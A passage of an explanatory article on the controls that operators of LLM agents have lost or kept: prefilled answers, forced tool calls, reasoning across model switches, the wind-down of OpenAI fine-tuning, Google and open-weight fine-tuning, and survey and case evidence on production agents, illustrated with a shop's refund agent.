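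Operators also used to be able to control the format by writing the first words of the model's answer, such as the opening of a data field, and letting the model continue. Anthropic and Google now reject this on recent models and direct operators to structured output instead. Rejecting these prefilled openings also rules out the safety remedy of starting a fine-tuned agent's responses with a prefix that makes it refuse harmful tasks.

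### Forced tool calls on Claude Opus 5.5

On older Claude models, an operator could require the model to call a tool, either a particular one or any on the list. For example, an operator whose only tools were "refund", "refuse" and "hand over" could ensure that every ticket ended in a decision. Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error if an operator tries to require a tool call. The operator can either let the model decide whether to call a tool or forbid it from calling any.

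Anthropic offers two substitutes. Strict tool use guarantees that the arguments of any tool call fit the schema, but the model may still write a message instead of calling a tool. Anthropic also advises customers to explain in the prompt when a tool applies. If the model ignored that instruction on 1% of 10,000 monthly tickets, 100 customers a month would get a reply but no decision, so the shop's code has to detect missing calls and send those tickets to staff.

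The other substitute is to ask for the decision as structured output and let the shop's code call the refund tool. This suits a bounded job better because every completed answer contains a decision, which the code can check before issuing a refund. The code still has to recognise a declined request, which Anthropic's service returns as a successful response with a special label.

Opus 5.5 also doesn't let operators turn reasoning off. Opus 5 allowed this, but Anthropic warns that without reasoning the model can occasionally write a tool call as plain text. A refund call written that way would appear in the reply and never reach the payment system.

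### Switching between models

Operators can route requests without a provider's permission, because they control where each request goes in their own code. But providers can affect what the next model receives when a conversation switches models. Anthropic now ties each block of Claude's reasoning to the model that wrote it. If a conversation moves to a model that can't read a block, the service removes the block and the request still succeeds.

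A conversation keeps its reasoning when it starts on Claude Haiku 4.5 and moves up to Opus 5.5, but loses it when it moves from Opus 5.5 down to a smaller Claude model. The smaller model then receives the customer's messages without the reasoning behind the first model's conclusion, which is another reason to move tickets only from the narrow model to the general one.

### Who still sells fine-tuning

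OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations* list. On 7 May 2026 it stopped organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. On 2 July it also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't create new training jobs from 6 January 2027, a date OpenAI kept in a later version of the list.

Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. It has already done this for some, setting 23 October 2026 as the last day for fine-tuned versions of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and others. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini remain available, and OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. OpenAI never offered fine-tuning for its newest models. *GPT-6 Astra* lists structured output as supported and fine-tuning as unsupported.

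A shop that uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini as its refund agent could therefore keep using it for some time, but couldn't retrain it if the refund policy changed after that January date.

Customers had three main objections to OpenAI's decision to wind down fine-tuning. One asked in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* whether the money spent on training a GPT-4.1 mini model would be wasted once OpenAI retired it, and only other customers answered. Another, who creates characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, said in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* that a prompt and retrieved documents weren't enough for a consistent personality. A third argued in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that the decision removes much of the appeal of OpenAI's services.

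These are individual complaints without measurements, but they contradict the idea that prompting replaces fine-tuning for everyone. OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning to businesses a year earlier. Its 2025 report *AI in the Enterprise*, as quoted by the software company Tessl, compares an ordinary GPT model to a "store-bought suit" and a fine-tuned model to a tailored one.

OpenAI recommends starting fine-tuning with 50 good examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, whereas Belcak and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 for a small model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 50 examples may teach a capable model a format or a tone but can't contain many of the exceptions in a refund policy.

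Google still sells fine-tuning, and supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Customers can train this model but can't lower its temperature, because Google's rule on sampling settings covers all releases after Gemini 3.6 Flash. If the model has the same defaults as 3.6 Flash, training that raises the probability of the right decision above 95% would still make the choice repeatable.

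However, Google's customers have had gaps in the service. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer had a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro model in production that was scheduled to shut down on 17 June 2026, and no Gemini 3 model was yet available for tuning. In *Allowlist request*, another customer had "exhausted prompt-level optimization" for a live interview system and asked for access to a restricted preview. Operators who depend on a tuned commercial model need a plan in case the provider retires it without offering a tunable successor.

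The documented fine-tuning option for Claude is much older. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (November 2024) announced the service when AWS was the only company to offer managed fine-tuning of a Claude model. AWS promised better accuracy, quality and consistency. The announcement does not show that customers can fine-tune any current Claude model.

### Running an open-weight model

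An operator that runs an open-weight model keeps all of these controls. It can set the temperature, fix the seed, read the token probabilities, block tokens, write the start of the model's answer and train a LoRA adapter. It can also turn on deterministic inference. No provider can withdraw the model, so the operator can keep the same weights as long as it has suitable hardware. The developer's advice still matters, because a small reasoning model may loop at temperature zero whoever runs it.

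Some providers offer services for fine-tuning open models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes one that trains models such as Llama 3.1, with full fine-tuning, LoRA or distillation from a larger model. An operator using it wouldn't have to build its own training system or depend on a closed model that only one company can run.

Operators who want this control often have to accept a less capable model. In Li and colleagues' test, for example, Qwen3.8-27B did worse than Claude Opus 5. Fine-tuning may narrow gaps like this, mainly on simple requests. For the refund shop, the sensible comparison is between a fine-tuned open model at a low temperature and an untuned commercial model at its default temperature, each run several times on the same saved tickets.

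### What operators report

Most operators seem to have relied on prompting before the restrictions arrived. *Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and examined 20 deployments through interviews. It reports that reliability was the main difficulty, and that 70% prompted existing models instead of training their own, 68% let an agent take at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

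These figures suggest that the end of OpenAI's fine-tuning affects a minority of operators. Short runs also make sense, because errors accumulate over many steps.

The survey describes what people chose to build but doesn't establish why. Operators may avoid fine-tuning because it doesn't help, or because they lack the data, staff or a provider that sells it. People whose agents failed may also have been less likely to take part. Reliance on human evaluation is another weakness, because someone who reads one answer to each ticket can't tell whether a second run would have given a different one.

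In December 2025, The Information reported on Vivint, a home-security company that used Salesforce's Agentforce for customer support. Vivint had told the agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't. Vivint and Salesforce then moved this step out of the model by adding what they called deterministic triggers, fixed rules that send the survey whatever the model does.

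Sending a survey after every conversation requires no judgement, so using a model could only add a chance of failure. Much of the refund job requires no judgement either. Code can count the days since delivery, compare the sum with $100 and require a lookup before any payment. The model still has to work out what the customer is asking for and whether a scratched kettle counts as faulty. The Vivint report illustrates the method but gives no failure rate before or after the change, so it doesn't show how much the change helped, if at all.

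OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers store and run tests, to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and shut down on 30 November. A shop that kept its saved tickets there would need to move them before the next model upgrade, when it most needs to run them as tests.
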